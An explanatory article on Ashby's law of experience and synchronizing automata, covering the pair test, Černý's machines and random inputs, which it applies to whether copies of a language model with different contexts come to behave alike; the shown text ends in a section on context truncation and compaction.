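# Synchronizing words and the law of experience: do identical AI copies given the same inputs come to behave alike?

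## What is Ashby's law of experience?

The law of experience is a principle of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. According to the law, identical machines that start in different states and then receive the same changing inputs tend to become more alike. Over time, each machine's state depends less on how it started and more on what has happened to it since. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby named the law and set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

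Ashby had brains, schools and economies in mind, but his law now applies more literally to copies of a language model, a program that reads and writes text. A company that offers such a model runs many copies, or running instances, of it at once. Every copy has the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, so the copies are close to being identical machines in Ashby's sense. Whether copies that receive the same inputs come to behave alike depends on what "alike" means and on several conditions that are easy to overlook. Both are easiest to see in machines with four or six states.

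### Machines, states and variety

Ashby defined a machine by how it behaves rather than what it is made of. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a determinate machine is anything whose present state fixes its next state. A table can describe such a machine by listing every state with its exactly one successor, which is also in the table. Mathematicians call such a table a single-valued map.

A machine's state is everything about it at one moment that, together with the next input, determines what it does next. Finding the state can take some work. In Ashby's example, a pendulum's angle alone does not predict its next position, because at a given angle it may be swinging either way. Predicting the next position requires both the angle and the angular velocity, which together are enough.

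Most machines also respond to something outside them. A machine with input (Ashby also wrote "transducer", and computer scientists say "finite automaton") has several tables over the same states, and the input selects the table that applies at each step. One of Ashby's illustrations has four states and three inputs:

| Present state | Next state under R1 | Next state under R2 | Next state under R3 |
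|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | b | d |
| b | d | a | c |
| c | d | d | d |
| d | b | c | b |

Variety is the number of distinct states in a set of machines at one moment. Ten copies of this machine, five at a and five at c, have a variety of 2. Ashby sometimes measured variety in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of this number, so four distinct states make 2 bits and a single state makes 0. When he writes that variety falls to zero, he means every machine is in the same state.

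Copies can become alike in two ways. State convergence means that they reach exactly the same state, while behavioural convergence means only that they give the same or similar outputs, whatever their states. Ashby describes a calculator that will produce a 1 or a 2 depending on how an operator magnetised its tape ten minutes before. Two such calculators with opposite tapes are in different states throughout, but their outputs are indistinguishable for ten minutes, until one gives a 1 and the other a 2. Ashby used the example to argue that an observer invokes memory when part of the machine is out of sight, but it also shows that behavioural convergence can be temporary.

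The law of experience is about states, but it also limits behaviour if each copy's state determines its output. A set of copies then cannot show more different outputs than it has different states, and copies in the same state must behave alike as long as they receive the same inputs.

### Why variety cannot rise

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a machine with no input and three states, in which A goes to B, B goes to C, and C stays at C. It applies these transitions to a row of ten letters, made up of four A's, three B's and three C's. After one step only B's and C's remain, so the variety, or number of distinct letters, has fallen from 3 to 2. After another step every letter is C. In a diagram of these transitions, two arrows may lead to the same state, but no state has two arrows leaving it. Differences can therefore disappear where arrows meet, but new ones cannot arise.

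The general proof takes a few lines. Let X be the set of states that the copies occupy now, f the table in force, and f(X) the set of states they occupy one step later. For each state y in f(X), pick one state x in X that f sends to y. Two different y's can never lead to the same pick, because f gives each x only one successor. The picks are therefore all different, and X has at least as many members as f(X):

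|f(X)| ≤ |X|

The two sides are equal exactly when f sends no two members of X to the same place. An input may change the table between steps, but the inequality holds at each step as long as all the copies use the same table at that step. It therefore holds over any sequence of inputs.

It follows that once copies share a state, they share every later state. A set that begins with n distinct states can lose variety at most n − 1 times, because only one distinct state then remains.

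Ashby allowed the set to be several real machines, a single machine on a series of occasions, or the list of states that a single machine might be in for all an observer knows. On the last reading, the theorem means that someone who knows a machine's table but cannot look inside it can only become less uncertain about its state as it runs. It also means that a machine left alone is a poor place to keep a message. Ashby imagined a cup of coffee carried to a prisoner, with one of three messages coded as hot, tepid or cold. After a short delay the coffee can only be tepid or cold, and after a long one it is cold whichever message the sender chose.

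Ashby thought that this decay of variety gave an exact meaning to the common remark that any system left to itself runs to some equilibrium. The remark is not true of every system. In a later edition of his other main book, *Design for a Brain*, he wrote that all isolated determinate systems go towards states of equilibrium, and *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook page on his work, counts this among his overstatements. The page gives the counterexample of a chaotic Hamiltonian system, an idealised mechanical system without friction, which can wander over nearly all the states open to it and never settle. The laws of motion of such a system determine its past as well as its future, so two different states never merge and variety stays constant. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a rise in variety.

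### What a change of input adds

A machine under a constant input behaves like a machine left alone. The variety among its copies falls to some minimum and stays there. Ashby's law concerns what happens when the input then changes for all the copies at once.

His own example has six states, A to F. Under an input P1, copies that start at A, B or D end at D, and copies that start at C, E or F end at E. The variety is then 2, and more P1 will not lower it. The experimenter then switches every copy to P2, under which D goes to E, E goes to B, and B stays where it is. After one step the two groups are at E and B, and after another both are at B. Neither input alone would have brought all the copies together. P2 from the start would have gathered most of them at B but left those that started at C and F at C. The order also matters, because applying P1 after P2 would move the groups at B and C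 to D and E, where they would remain apart.

Ashby gave the condition in terms of basins. A basin is the set of all states that lead, under a given input, to the same resting state or repeating cycle. Switching the input causes a further fall in the number of distinct states if two or more of the old resting states lie in one basin of the new input.

The loss is easier to recognize as one-way in a machine with four states. Suppose P1 sends A and B to B, and C and D to D, while P2 sends every state to A. Four copies of the machine start, one in each state.

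| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | 4 |
| After P1 | B | B | D | D | 2 |
| After P1 again | B | B | D | D | 2 |
| After P2 | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| After P1 | B | B | B | B | 1 |

Returning to P1 does not send any copies back to D, where some were under P1 before. D is still available, but all four copies are now at A, and P1 sends A to B. Their common state contains no information about which copy started where. Being at B does show that P1 came last, because a final P2 would have put them at A. In Ashby's words, information put in by changing the input "tends to destroy and replace information about the system's initial state".

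Ashby had worked on the idea for some years before the book. An entry from early 1952 in *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1951) is headed "Experience, law of" and says that every change of a parameter (his word for an input) "allows (or forces)" the information in a set of machines to drop to a lower level. A little later in the same volume, he noted that returning a parameter to an earlier value can cause a further loss, even though that value had already done all it could. The machine with inputs R1, R2 and R3 shows how this happens. When the input is held at R1, copies that began in all four states soon occupy only b and d, and the two groups then swap places at every step. One step of R3 moves them to c and b, still two groups, and returning to R1 sends both to d. The copies then keep alternating between b and d, but all together, so convergence does not mean that the machines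 come to rest. In *Volume 16 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1952), he shortened the idea to "Input makes for uniformity".

In the book, Ashby described a practical use for the theorem. Suppose a researcher experiments every day on a complicated machine and wants it to start each morning in the same state, but it has too many hard-to-reach parts to set one by one. Giving the machine the same sequence of inputs each morning will tend to bring it to a standard state, though the researcher may never learn which one. A longer sequence makes it more likely that the machine reaches that state.

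Ashby also offered a human example, more cautiously. Boys of marked individuality who have all been through one school may come out with ways more typical of the school than of their earlier selves. Ashby wrote that this was "perhaps" something of the same sort, and left how much of the uniformity the law explains to further research. The school is a much weaker example than the morning routine, because the boys are not replicates of one machine and the likeness people notice is in their manners, which is behavioural convergence at most.

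Ashby also held that very large systems are "exactly as subject to" the law "as small" ones, and that it might therefore apply to the brain and to society. This is right for the part he could prove, since the proof does not depend on the number of states. But large machines need not lose their differences to the same extent as small ones, or as fast. A machine with a million states, only two of which ever merge, satisfies the theorem and keeps nearly all its variety. Ashby's expectation that large systems would often show the effect more smoothly, by a kind of averaging, is a guess about typical large systems.

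### When variety actually falls

The proof shows that variety cannot rise. The further claim that it *tends to fall* is true of a given machine only if some input merges states that the copies actually occupy.

Ashby said "usually" because a map that merges no states is "a very special type of transformation". With ten states there are ten billion possible tables, and only about 3.6 million of them, fewer than one in two thousand, keep all ten states distinct. One of his exercises gives an estimate of how many states a typical table loses. In it, n hunters come upon n deer and each shoots one deer at random, just as each of n states might go to a state picked at random. The probability that no state goes to a given state is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows, so about 63% of the states remain after the first step. If each further input brings a new random table, a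 remaining fraction x shrinks to about 1 − e⁻ˣ, which gives 47% after the second step and 37% after the third.

But nobody draws real machines at random from the set of all tables, and many, such as computer memory, are useful because they keep states apart. Two accurate clocks that start five minutes apart stay five minutes apart. Three chapters before the law, Ashby set as an exercise a machine with four states and four inputs in which every input only rearranges the states. No sequence of those inputs will bring together two copies that start in different states. A machine can also scramble its starting state thoroughly without losing information about it. In a parlour trick from the same chapter as the law, a member of the audience thinks of two digits, multiplies one by 5, adds 7, doubles the result and adds the other digit. The conjurer subtracts 14 and reads off both digits, because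 the result is 10a + b + 14, which is different for each of the hundred possible pairs.

Computer scientists call a machine a permutation automaton if each input only rearranges its states. They use the term synchronizing word for an input sequence that brings every copy of a machine to the same state, whatever state each copy started in. A machine can also fall between these extremes, so that its copies lose some of the variety in their states but never all of it.

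Ashby added that the inputs must change, and that being equal across the copies is not enough. This is slightly too strong, because in the four-state machine, holding the input at P2 merges all the copies. Further merging requires a change only once the copies are in as few distinct states as the present input can bring them to, and even then only some changes help.

### The assumptions

Everything so far rests on four assumptions, and if any one of them fails, copies that have already converged can separate again.

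- The machines are identical, so that one table serves for all of them. If two machines are in the same state and their tables differ in the entry for that state, they part at the next step and variety rises from 1 to 2.
- The machines are determinate. Where chance chooses between two successors, copies in one state may go different ways. Ashby noted that an observer can sometimes recover predictability by following the probability instead of the event: nobody can foretell the next colour on a roulette wheel, but the chance of red stays the same. Identical wheels share that chance and still land on different colours.
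- The copies receive the same input at the same moment. In the four-state machine, P1 and then P2 leaves a copy at A, while P2 and then P1 leaves it at B. Two copies can therefore have had exactly the same inputs, in a different order, and end up in different states.
- Nothing else acts on the machines. Ashby meant "input" very broadly. For a living thing he took it to cover "all variables whose change directly affects the organism", which for a schoolboy includes his family, his friends and his health as well as his lessons.

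The law is still relevant when one of these assumptions fails. If a disturbance puts two copies of the four-state machine in different states, the next P2 that both receive puts them back in the same state. In a permutation automaton, no shared input could remove that difference. For machines that meet the assumptions only roughly, how alike the copies stay depends on how often disturbances separate them and how often shared inputs merge them again.

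## When does a shared input force every copy into one state?

Ashby proved that shared inputs never increase the variety among identical copies, but his proof does not guarantee that the variety ever reaches 1. Whether it can depends on the machine's table, and an exact test exists for machines with finitely many states.

### Synchronizing words

Let Q be the set of a machine's states. Computer scientists call the possible inputs letters, and any finite sequence of letters a word. If q is a state and w a word, q·w stands for the state that a copy reaches when it starts at q and reads w. If one copy starts in each state of Q, then Q·w is the set of states they occupy after reading w. The word w is synchronizing if q·w is the same state for every q in Q, or in symbols

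|Q·w| = 1

A machine with such a word is a synchronizing automaton, and the length of its shortest synchronizing word is its reset threshold.

Ashby's machine with the inputs R1, R2 and R3 has a synchronizing word, R1 R1 R3 R1. Copies that start spread across all four states are in b, c and d after the first R1, and in b and d after the second. R3 then moves these two groups to c and b, and the last R1 sends both to d. No shorter word works, so the reset threshold is 4.

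A stream of inputs brings the copies into one state as soon as it contains a synchronizing word anywhere. Letters before the word only change which states the copies are in when it begins, and the word works from any state. Each letter after it moves all the copies to the same next state. This is why a longer morning routine gave Ashby's researcher a better chance of success.

### The pair test

A machine has a synchronizing word exactly when, for every pair of states, some word merges the two, so it is enough to look at two copies at a time. Trying words one by one would never prove that a machine has no synchronizing word, because there are infinitely many to try. Following every possible set of occupied states would settle the matter, but n states form 2ⁿ sets.

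One direction is immediate, since a synchronizing word merges every pair. For the other, suppose that every pair has a merging word and that copies start in all n states. Giving every copy a word that merges two occupied states lowers the variety by at least 1. The other copies may move too, but any two states occupied afterward also have a merging word, so the step can be repeated until only one state is occupied. This takes at most n − 1 rounds, and the words used, joined in order, form a synchronizing word.

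The test first marks every pair of states that a single letter merges. It then marks every pair that some letter sends to a marked pair, and repeats this step until no new marks appear. The machine has a synchronizing word if and only if every pair is marked. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026) gives the running time as proportional to the number of letters times the square of the number of states. A machine with 1,000 states has 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows whether a faster test exists for machines in general.

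The argument also limits how long the word has to be. The shortest word that merges two states never takes them through the same pair twice, so it has at most as many letters as there are pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2. There are at most n − 1 rounds, so the whole word has fewer than n³/2 letters.

The proof requires every pair of the machine's states to have a merging word. If some pairs can never merge, a group of copies may be unable to merge even when every pair of states it occupies can, because a word that merges two copies may send the others to states that can never merge. Deciding whether a given group can merge is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are far harder than the pair test.

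### Černý's machine

The best-known synchronizing automata come from the mathematician Jan Černý, who introduced them in the 1960s. His machine with four states has them arranged in a circle and numbered 0 to 3. The letter b moves every copy one step round the circle. The letter a moves a copy from 0 to 1 and leaves copies in the other three states where they are. The word abbbabbba synchronizes it:

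| Letter read | Occupied states | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| a | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| b | 0, 2, 3 | 3 |
| b | 0, 1, 3 | 3 |
| b | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| a | 1, 2 | 2 |
| b | 2, 3 | 2 |
| b | 0, 3 | 2 |
| b | 0, 1 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 1 |

Only the input *a* merges states, and it merges only 0 with 1. Once a copy has left state 0, another *a* has no effect until *b* inputs have brought copies back to both 0 and 1.

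The shortest word that brings every copy into one state has nine letters. Starting with b is wasted, since all four states stay occupied. After a first a, three states are occupied, and there are two direct ways to get down to two. The word bba takes three letters and leaves copies at 1 and 3, while bbba takes four and leaves them at 1 and 2. Merging 1 and 3 takes six more letters (babbba), for a total of ten counting the first a. Merging 1 and 2 takes only four more, for a total of nine. A greedy search, which always makes the quickest merger available, finds the ten-letter word. Its last merger is as slow as a merger of two states can be, because the copies pass through all six possible pairs of states on the way.

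Černý built one such machine for every number of states. *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (Volkov, 2025) records his proof that the shortest synchronizing word for n states has length (n − 1)². The word repeats a block of one a and n − 1 b's, in that order, n − 2 times and then ends with another a.

### Differences that no input removes

If b were the only letter in Černý's machine, the machine would be a permutation automaton and its copies would never lose any variety. A synchronizing automaton needs at least one letter that merges states, but having one doesn't guarantee synchronization. Suppose the letter a sent state 0 to 2 instead of 1. Then a would preserve the parity of every state, and b would still reverse it. A copy that started in an even state would therefore never meet one that started in an odd state, and the variety could fall from 4 to 2 but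 no further.

Some groups of permutations avoid this trap. The survey *Synchronizing groups and weakly perfect graphs* (2026) calls a group synchronizing if adding any letter that is not a permutation makes full synchronization possible. Such a group must be primitive, meaning it preserves no division of the states into blocks. The rotations of four states fail because they preserve the division into even and odd states.

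The same obstacle occurs in decoders, which split a stream of letters into codewords. *Quadratic reset bounds for finite maximal prefix codes* (Chadha, 2026) gives two small examples. The first code has the codewords a, ba and bb. Its decoder has two states: between codewords, or one b into a codeword. An a completes a codeword from either state, so decoders that joined the stream at different points agree from the first a onwards.

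The other code has the codewords aa, ab, ba and bb. A decoder that joins one letter late groups the letters into the wrong pairs, and nothing in the stream can correct it. This decoder is not a permutation automaton, because any one letter takes copies in its three states (between codewords, after an a, after a b) to only two. But copies that differ in parity, meaning whether they have read an even or an odd number of letters since they were last between codewords, continue to differ. The two codes use the same letters and differ little in size, so a machine's size and range of inputs are poor guides to whether its copies will converge.

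### How long the shortest word can be

The Černý conjecture is that the reset threshold of a synchronizing automaton with n states never exceeds (n − 1)², the value reached by Černý's own automata. The proved bounds are much weaker. Building on the greedy method, Jean-Éric Pin and Péter Frankl showed in the 1980s that a set of k occupied states can always be made smaller with at most (n − k + 2)(n − k + 1)/2 letters. Adding these up for k from n down to 2 gives an upper bound of (n³ − n)/6 on the reset threshold. Szykuła later lowered the leading coefficient from 0.1667 to 0.1664, and Yaroslav Shitov lowered it to about 0.1654, which is still the best proved. For 100 states, the conjectured bound is 9,801 letters, and the best proved bound is about 165,000.

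The conjecture was still open in late 2026. Szykuła's survey of open problems, from August, begins with it, and *G+ Method and Černý Conjecture* (Păun, 2026), from November, still treats it as unproved. Avraham Trahtman posted several claimed proofs over the years, the latest in February 2024, but that month he wrote to Volkov that he had found an error. The conjecture has been proved for some special classes of machines. *The Černý Conjecture for One-Cluster Automata via Annular Spectral Descent* (Zhu, July 2026) proves it for every machine in which some letter, repeated often enough, carries all the copies into the same cycle. Zhu found the proof with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This class includes Černý's own machines, since b carries every copy round a single circle, and the decoders of prefix codes like Chadha's.

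For most purposes, the structure of the machine matters more than the exact limit. Chadha proved that if a decoder of this kind has codewords of at most k letters and has a synchronizing word, then it has one of at most (k − 1)(4k − 5) letters. With codewords of up to ten letters over a two-letter alphabet, the decoder can have more than a thousand states. Černý's formula would then give a limit of over a million letters, while Chadha's bound is 315.

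Finding a synchronizing word is easy, because the proof of the pair test also shows how to build one. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, as *On smallest synchronizing terms over constant alphabets* (2026) notes, so no known method solves every case in time bounded by a fixed power of n. Someone who wants to bring copies together can usually accept a longer word, so the difficulty matters more to someone who wants a guarantee that no short input will force them into one state.

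### Random machines

Szykuła also considers machines whose tables are drawn at random, with every successor equally likely. If such a machine has n states and only one letter, the probability that it is synchronizing is 1/n, because the copies all converge only if the arrows form a tree that leads to a single resting state, and nⁿ⁻¹ of the nⁿ possible tables have this form. According to *Fast Synchronization of Random Automata* (2014), Mikhail Berlinkov proved that a random machine with two letters fails to be synchronizing with a probability of about 1/n, up to a constant factor. So Ashby was right, for random tables, to stress that the input must change, since some mixture of two letters almost always brings all the copies together and repeating one letter almost never does.

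The mixed word can also be short. Chapuy and Perarnau (2022), in *Short Synchronizing Words for Random Automata*, proved that a random two-letter machine with n states has a synchronizing word of length at most of order √n log n, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. They showed that there is almost always a word of slightly more than log₂ n letters that acts like a single tree-shaped letter, so repeating it gathers all the copies at the root of the tree. Such a word is plausible because there are more than n words of that length. If each behaved like a random letter, with a 1/n chance of forming a tree, at least one would probably do so. But the words share letters and so are not independent, and the result therefore needs a careful proof.

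Computer experiments reported by Szykuła, on machines with up to 10,000 states, suggest that the true figure is nearer √n. For a million states, √n is 1,000, whereas Černý's conjectured worst case is about a trillion letters. Like Ashby's estimate for random tables, these results describe typical tables, not any particular machine.

### Random inputs

Often nobody chooses the inputs with synchronization in mind. If they arrive at random and all the copies receive the same ones, the copies of a synchronizing automaton will still end up in one state. Suppose that the machine has a synchronizing word of L letters, and that each of k letters is equally likely at every step. Cut the stream into blocks of L letters. Each block is the synchronizing word with probability k⁻ᴸ, so the probability that the word is absent from the first m blocks is

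(1 − k⁻ᴸ)ᵐ

which shrinks towards 0 as m grows. The chance here is in the shared inputs, not inside each copy.

This argument gives only a loose upper bound on the average wait, which for Černý's four-state machine is 9 × 2⁹ = 4,608 letters. Many longer words also synchronize the machine, so the actual average is much lower. Calculating the average wait from each set of occupied states gives exactly 50 letters when copies start in all four states.

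For other machines the wait is enormous. *Synchronizing automata with random inputs* (2014) describes a series of machines for which the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of states. A simple lock with n positions shows how this can happen. The letter a moves the lock up one position and b returns it to the bottom, but once it reaches the top it stays there whatever letter comes next. A run of n − 1 a's takes every copy to the top. In a random stream, the first b sends every copy below the top to the bottom, so the variety soon falls to 2. The copies at the bottom then need n − 1 a's in a row to reach the top. With 31 positions, 30 chosen letters are enough, but a random stream takes about two billion on average. For almost all of that time, the copies look as if they have settled permanently into two groups.

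Random machines under random inputs lie between these cases. Cheng (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*, followed two copies of a random two-letter machine that start in different states and read the same random stream. After a short initial period, two copies that are still apart merge at the next letter with a probability close to 1/n. After cn letters, the fraction of streams that leave them apart is therefore close to

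(1 − 1/n)ᶜⁿ ≈ e⁻ᶜ

On a machine with a million states, about 37% of streams still leave the two copies in different states after a million letters, and about 5% do after three million. Reducing that fraction to one in a million takes roughly n log n letters, where n is the number of states, or about 14 million here. Cheng's result refuted a conjecture by Fish and Reyzin about how soon such copies reach the same state.

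Deliberately chosen inputs work far faster. *Synchronizing random automata through repeated 'a' inputs* (2023) shows that on a typical random machine with n states, a word of order log n letters can merge any chosen pair of states. For a million states, log₂ n is about 20. Copies that share a history nobody designed may therefore stay in different states for a very long time, even though a short, well-chosen sequence would have brought them together.

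### Several kinds of machine

A group with several kinds of machine can still lose its differences, even when the word that resets one kind doesn't reset another. Suppose w₁ resets the first kind, w₂ resets the second, and both kinds can read the same letters. Then the word w₁w₂ resets both. After w₁, all copies of the first kind are in one state, and they stay together as they read w₂. Copies of the second kind may still be in many states after w₁, but w₂ brings them all to one state, whichever states they were in.

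Fernau and Rystsov (2026), in *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata*, treat the two machines as one larger machine whose state combines one state from each. Its reset threshold is at least the larger of the two machines' thresholds and at most their sum. It can equal the sum because some pairs of machines share no useful letters. For example, one machine may be a counter that advances only on *a* and stops at its top position, while the other is a similar counter that advances only on *b*.

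The argument extends to any finite collection of synchronizing machines. A machine with four states and two letters has 65,536 possible tables, and by known bounds each synchronizing one has a synchronizing word of at most nine letters. Joining these words gives a sequence of fewer than 600,000 letters that resets every synchronizing machine of this size. A random stream of a's and b's will eventually contain that sequence too.

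Using different designs preserves some differences between copies. The combined word makes copies of one kind agree with one another, but it does not make the two kinds behave alike, because each still follows its own table. A kind with no synchronizing word also keeps its differences, whatever the others do. But mixing the kinds cannot preserve information about where copies of a synchronizing kind started.

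### Tilting a board

*Tilt Automata* (Fekete, Friemel and colleagues, 2026) studies a physical version of the problem, motivated by drug delivery. Doctors might want to gather many tiny drug-carrying particles at one place in the body. Particles that small cannot steer themselves, so an external force, such as a magnetic field, would push them all in the same direction at once.

In the mathematical model, particles lie on the squares of a board with walls, and each tilt makes every particle slide up, down, left or right until it hits a wall. Particles that reach the same square merge. The squares are the states, the four tilts are the letters, and a sequence of tilts that gathers particles from every square into one is a synchronizing word. On a rectangular board with no inner walls, tilting up and then left collects every particle in the top left corner. For one irregular board, Fekete and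 colleagues give the synchronizing word up, left, down, left, up.

Repeating a tilt does nothing, because the particles are already against a wall. This is an example of Ashby's point that a constant input soon has all the effect it can. Tilting right and then left has the same effect as tilting left alone, so each tilt in a useful sequence is at a right angle to the one before.

On some boards, the particles cannot be gathered. They may slide into separate parts of a board and have no way back. On another board, every position the particles reach can be reached from every other, but they always occupy different squares. This is the same kind of obstacle as the decoder's parity. Where gathering is possible, a computer can find a sequence whose length grows at most as the cube of the number of corners, and some boards need sequences whose length grows as the square. Finding the shortest sequence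 is NP-hard even in simple mazes.

As in Ashby's theorem, the particles can also represent the possible positions of a single object, such as a robot that could be on any square and cannot see where it is. A gathering sequence takes the robot to a known square, although it never learns where it began.

### When an opponent chooses some of the inputs

Random inputs are chosen without regard to whether the copies merge, but some inputs may come from a person or process that works to keep them apart. Lipin and Volkov (2026), in *Adversarial Synchronization*, model this as a game between Alice and Bob. The game starts with a token on every state. Alice and Bob take turns choosing a letter, with Alice going first, and all the tokens move accordingly. When several tokens land on the same state, only one stays. Alice wins if a single token is left, and Bob wins if he can keep at least two for ever.

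As with the pair test, we only need to study two tokens. If Bob can keep some two tokens apart, he can ignore all the others. If Alice can merge any two, she can merge one pair after another until a single token is left.

Bob wins on every Černý machine with three or more states. Alice could synchronize the four-state machine in nine letters if she chose them all, but Bob can stop her by repeating each letter she plays. The tokens that start at 1 and 3 then never merge. If Alice plays a, neither moves, and neither moves when Bob repeats it. If she plays b, they move to 2 and 0, and Bob's b moves them to 3 and 1. Either way, one token is at 1 and the other at 3 after Bob's reply.

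On other machines Alice wins at once. For example, a single a resets the decoder for the codewords a, ba and bb before Bob can interfere. Lipin and Volkov also let Bob answer each of Alice's letters with a word of any length. If Alice can win even then, the machine has a synchronizing word with fewer letters than it has states. So only machines that would converge quickly without interference can withstand this much of it. This no longer follows if the rules cap the length of Bob's replies. For every cap, there are machines on which Alice wins even though the reset threshold grows as the square of the number of states.

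## Can a language model forget how it started?

Shared inputs can bring copies in different states into the same state only if some input sends two different states to the same state. A language model that keeps everything it reads has no such input, because each new token makes its state longer without changing the earlier part. Models in use do lose parts of their past, but only when software drops or summarizes text, or when the model's design limits how much it can hold.

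### The state of a running model

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, or list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector. After the last layer, the last token's vector determines a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

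The weights, the context and any saved memory determine what a copy does next. The weights are the same in every copy and stay fixed during use, so they correspond to Ashby's table. The context is the text the copy can currently read, including its own earlier output, and is the main difference between copies. Saved memory consists of notes or files outside the context that software can load into it later.

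A running transformer also has a key-value cache. For every token, each layer computes a key, which determines how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and a value, which is the information that gets weighted. The software stores both to avoid computing them again. In an ordinary transformer, the weights and the context determine the cache, so it adds nothing to the state. If someone deleted the cache and rebuilt it from the text, the copy would go on as before, apart from rounding errors.

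### Why shared text never merges two contexts

Suppose one copy has the context s, another has a different context s′, and both then read the same text w. Their contexts become sw and s′w, which still differ, because deleting w from the end of each gives back s and s′. This is true for every w, so the machine has no synchronizing word. For example, if one copy was first told to be cheerful and another to be brief, their contexts would still differ by a word near the beginning after both had read the same encyclopedia.

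In this respect the model resembles a permutation automaton, in which copies that start in different states stay in different states. But a permutation automaton can return to an earlier state, and the model can't because its context only grows. Every model has a maximum context length, so the argument applies only until the context is full.

Two different texts might still have the same effect inside the network. The next token depends on the context only through the last token's final vector, so two contexts that produced exactly the same vector would give exactly the same probabilities. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in an idealized transformer this almost never happens. If r(s; θ) is the final vector for the prompt s in a model with weights θ, then with probability one

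s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the maximum length. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The theorem assumes that training starts from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, that it takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, and that every part of the network is real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in the plane has no area. The first case is ruled out if even one choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors. One such choice makes the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts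 the same vector. A training step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot turn a region with volume into a set with none, so the probability stays zero after training.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six families of trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code, compared about five billion pairs and found none with the same vector. For the ten prompts with the closest vectors, they tried every possible next token and compared another 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. They wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors that one layer computes for all its tokens. In a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

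These tests provide less evidence about copies with a shared history than you might expect from their size. When copies start differently and then read the same text, their inputs end with a long shared passage. The 343 billion pairs instead have the same beginning and differ in the last token, and prompts drawn at random almost never share a long ending.

The theorem also assumes real numbers, but computers round them. For example, a final vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that at a length of about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must collide, meaning they produce the same vector. Such pairs may be very hard to find. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions at full precision or when the network's internal values were rounded to 8 bits, but found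 some at 4 bits. The pairs that were hardest to separate also became closer as contexts grew longer. Even an exact collision would not be state convergence, because the contexts would still differ and a later token could reveal the difference.

### Different states, nearly the same output

Injectivity guarantees that two vectors differ, but the difference may be too small to change what the model writes. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from vectors to next-token probabilities, so in exact arithmetic two contexts almost never give the same probabilities. But one context may give a word a probability of 0.60 and the other 0.61. At temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, both copies would write that word.

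Attention can shrink a difference between two copies. It takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, so if it weights n tokens equally and one of them differs, the average changes by only 1/n of that difference. In *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a text and the same text with its last token repeated. If information about position fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the text grows. In Google's Gemma 7B, strings of about 50 ones brought the difference between the vectors near the limit of the machine's precision. Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model, began to give the wrong last digit for strings of about 300 digits that were all ones except for a final zero. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart in Gemma.

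These strings are unusual, and the effect does not show that a transformer loses the start of a context first. Barbero and colleagues also showed that information from earlier tokens has more routes through the layers to the final position, and so more chances to survive. Attention can put nearly all its weight on one distant token when a question makes that token relevant.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) introduces a measure of how much the start of a text still affects a model's predictions. This measure, "Effective Remembrance", is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's next-token probabilities for the full text and for the same text without its beginning. A score of 0 means that removing the beginning doesn't change the probabilities, and 1 is the largest possible change. If two copies have different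 beginnings and the same later text, the distance between their probabilities, measured the same way, is at most the sum of their two scores.

A low score at one moment does not guarantee a low score later. If one copy has read a password and the other has not, they may answer a hundred cooking questions the same way and then differ when asked for the password. The copies are like Ashby's two calculators with different tapes.

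### Starting again, truncating and summarizing

Starting a new conversation erases the most, because the software replaces the context with a standard opening. All copies with the same opening are then in the same state, whatever they read before, unless they have saved memory. In automata theory, a new conversation is a single letter that resets the machine. The software has to apply this letter, because no text that a user types into an existing conversation has the same effect.

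Truncation drops the oldest text when the context gets too long. If the software keeps only the last K tokens and recomputes the cache from them, any K shared tokens form a synchronizing word. No shorter word works, because the newest token of the old context isn't dropped until the Kth new token arrives. A model with K = 100,000 has an astronomical number of possible contexts, but after 100,000 shared tokens every copy has the same one. If the software also keeps the opening instructions, copies that started with different instructions will not end up with the same context, because any difference in the instructions remains.

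Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, now mostly rely on compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces most of the context. According to *Slipstream* (2026), earlier systems dropped the oldest messages or outdated tool results, but details that seem incidental can matter later. Under the compaction rule in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a context z of at most B tokens stays unchanged. If z is longer, a summary C(z) replaces it and becomes the agent's only record of what happened.

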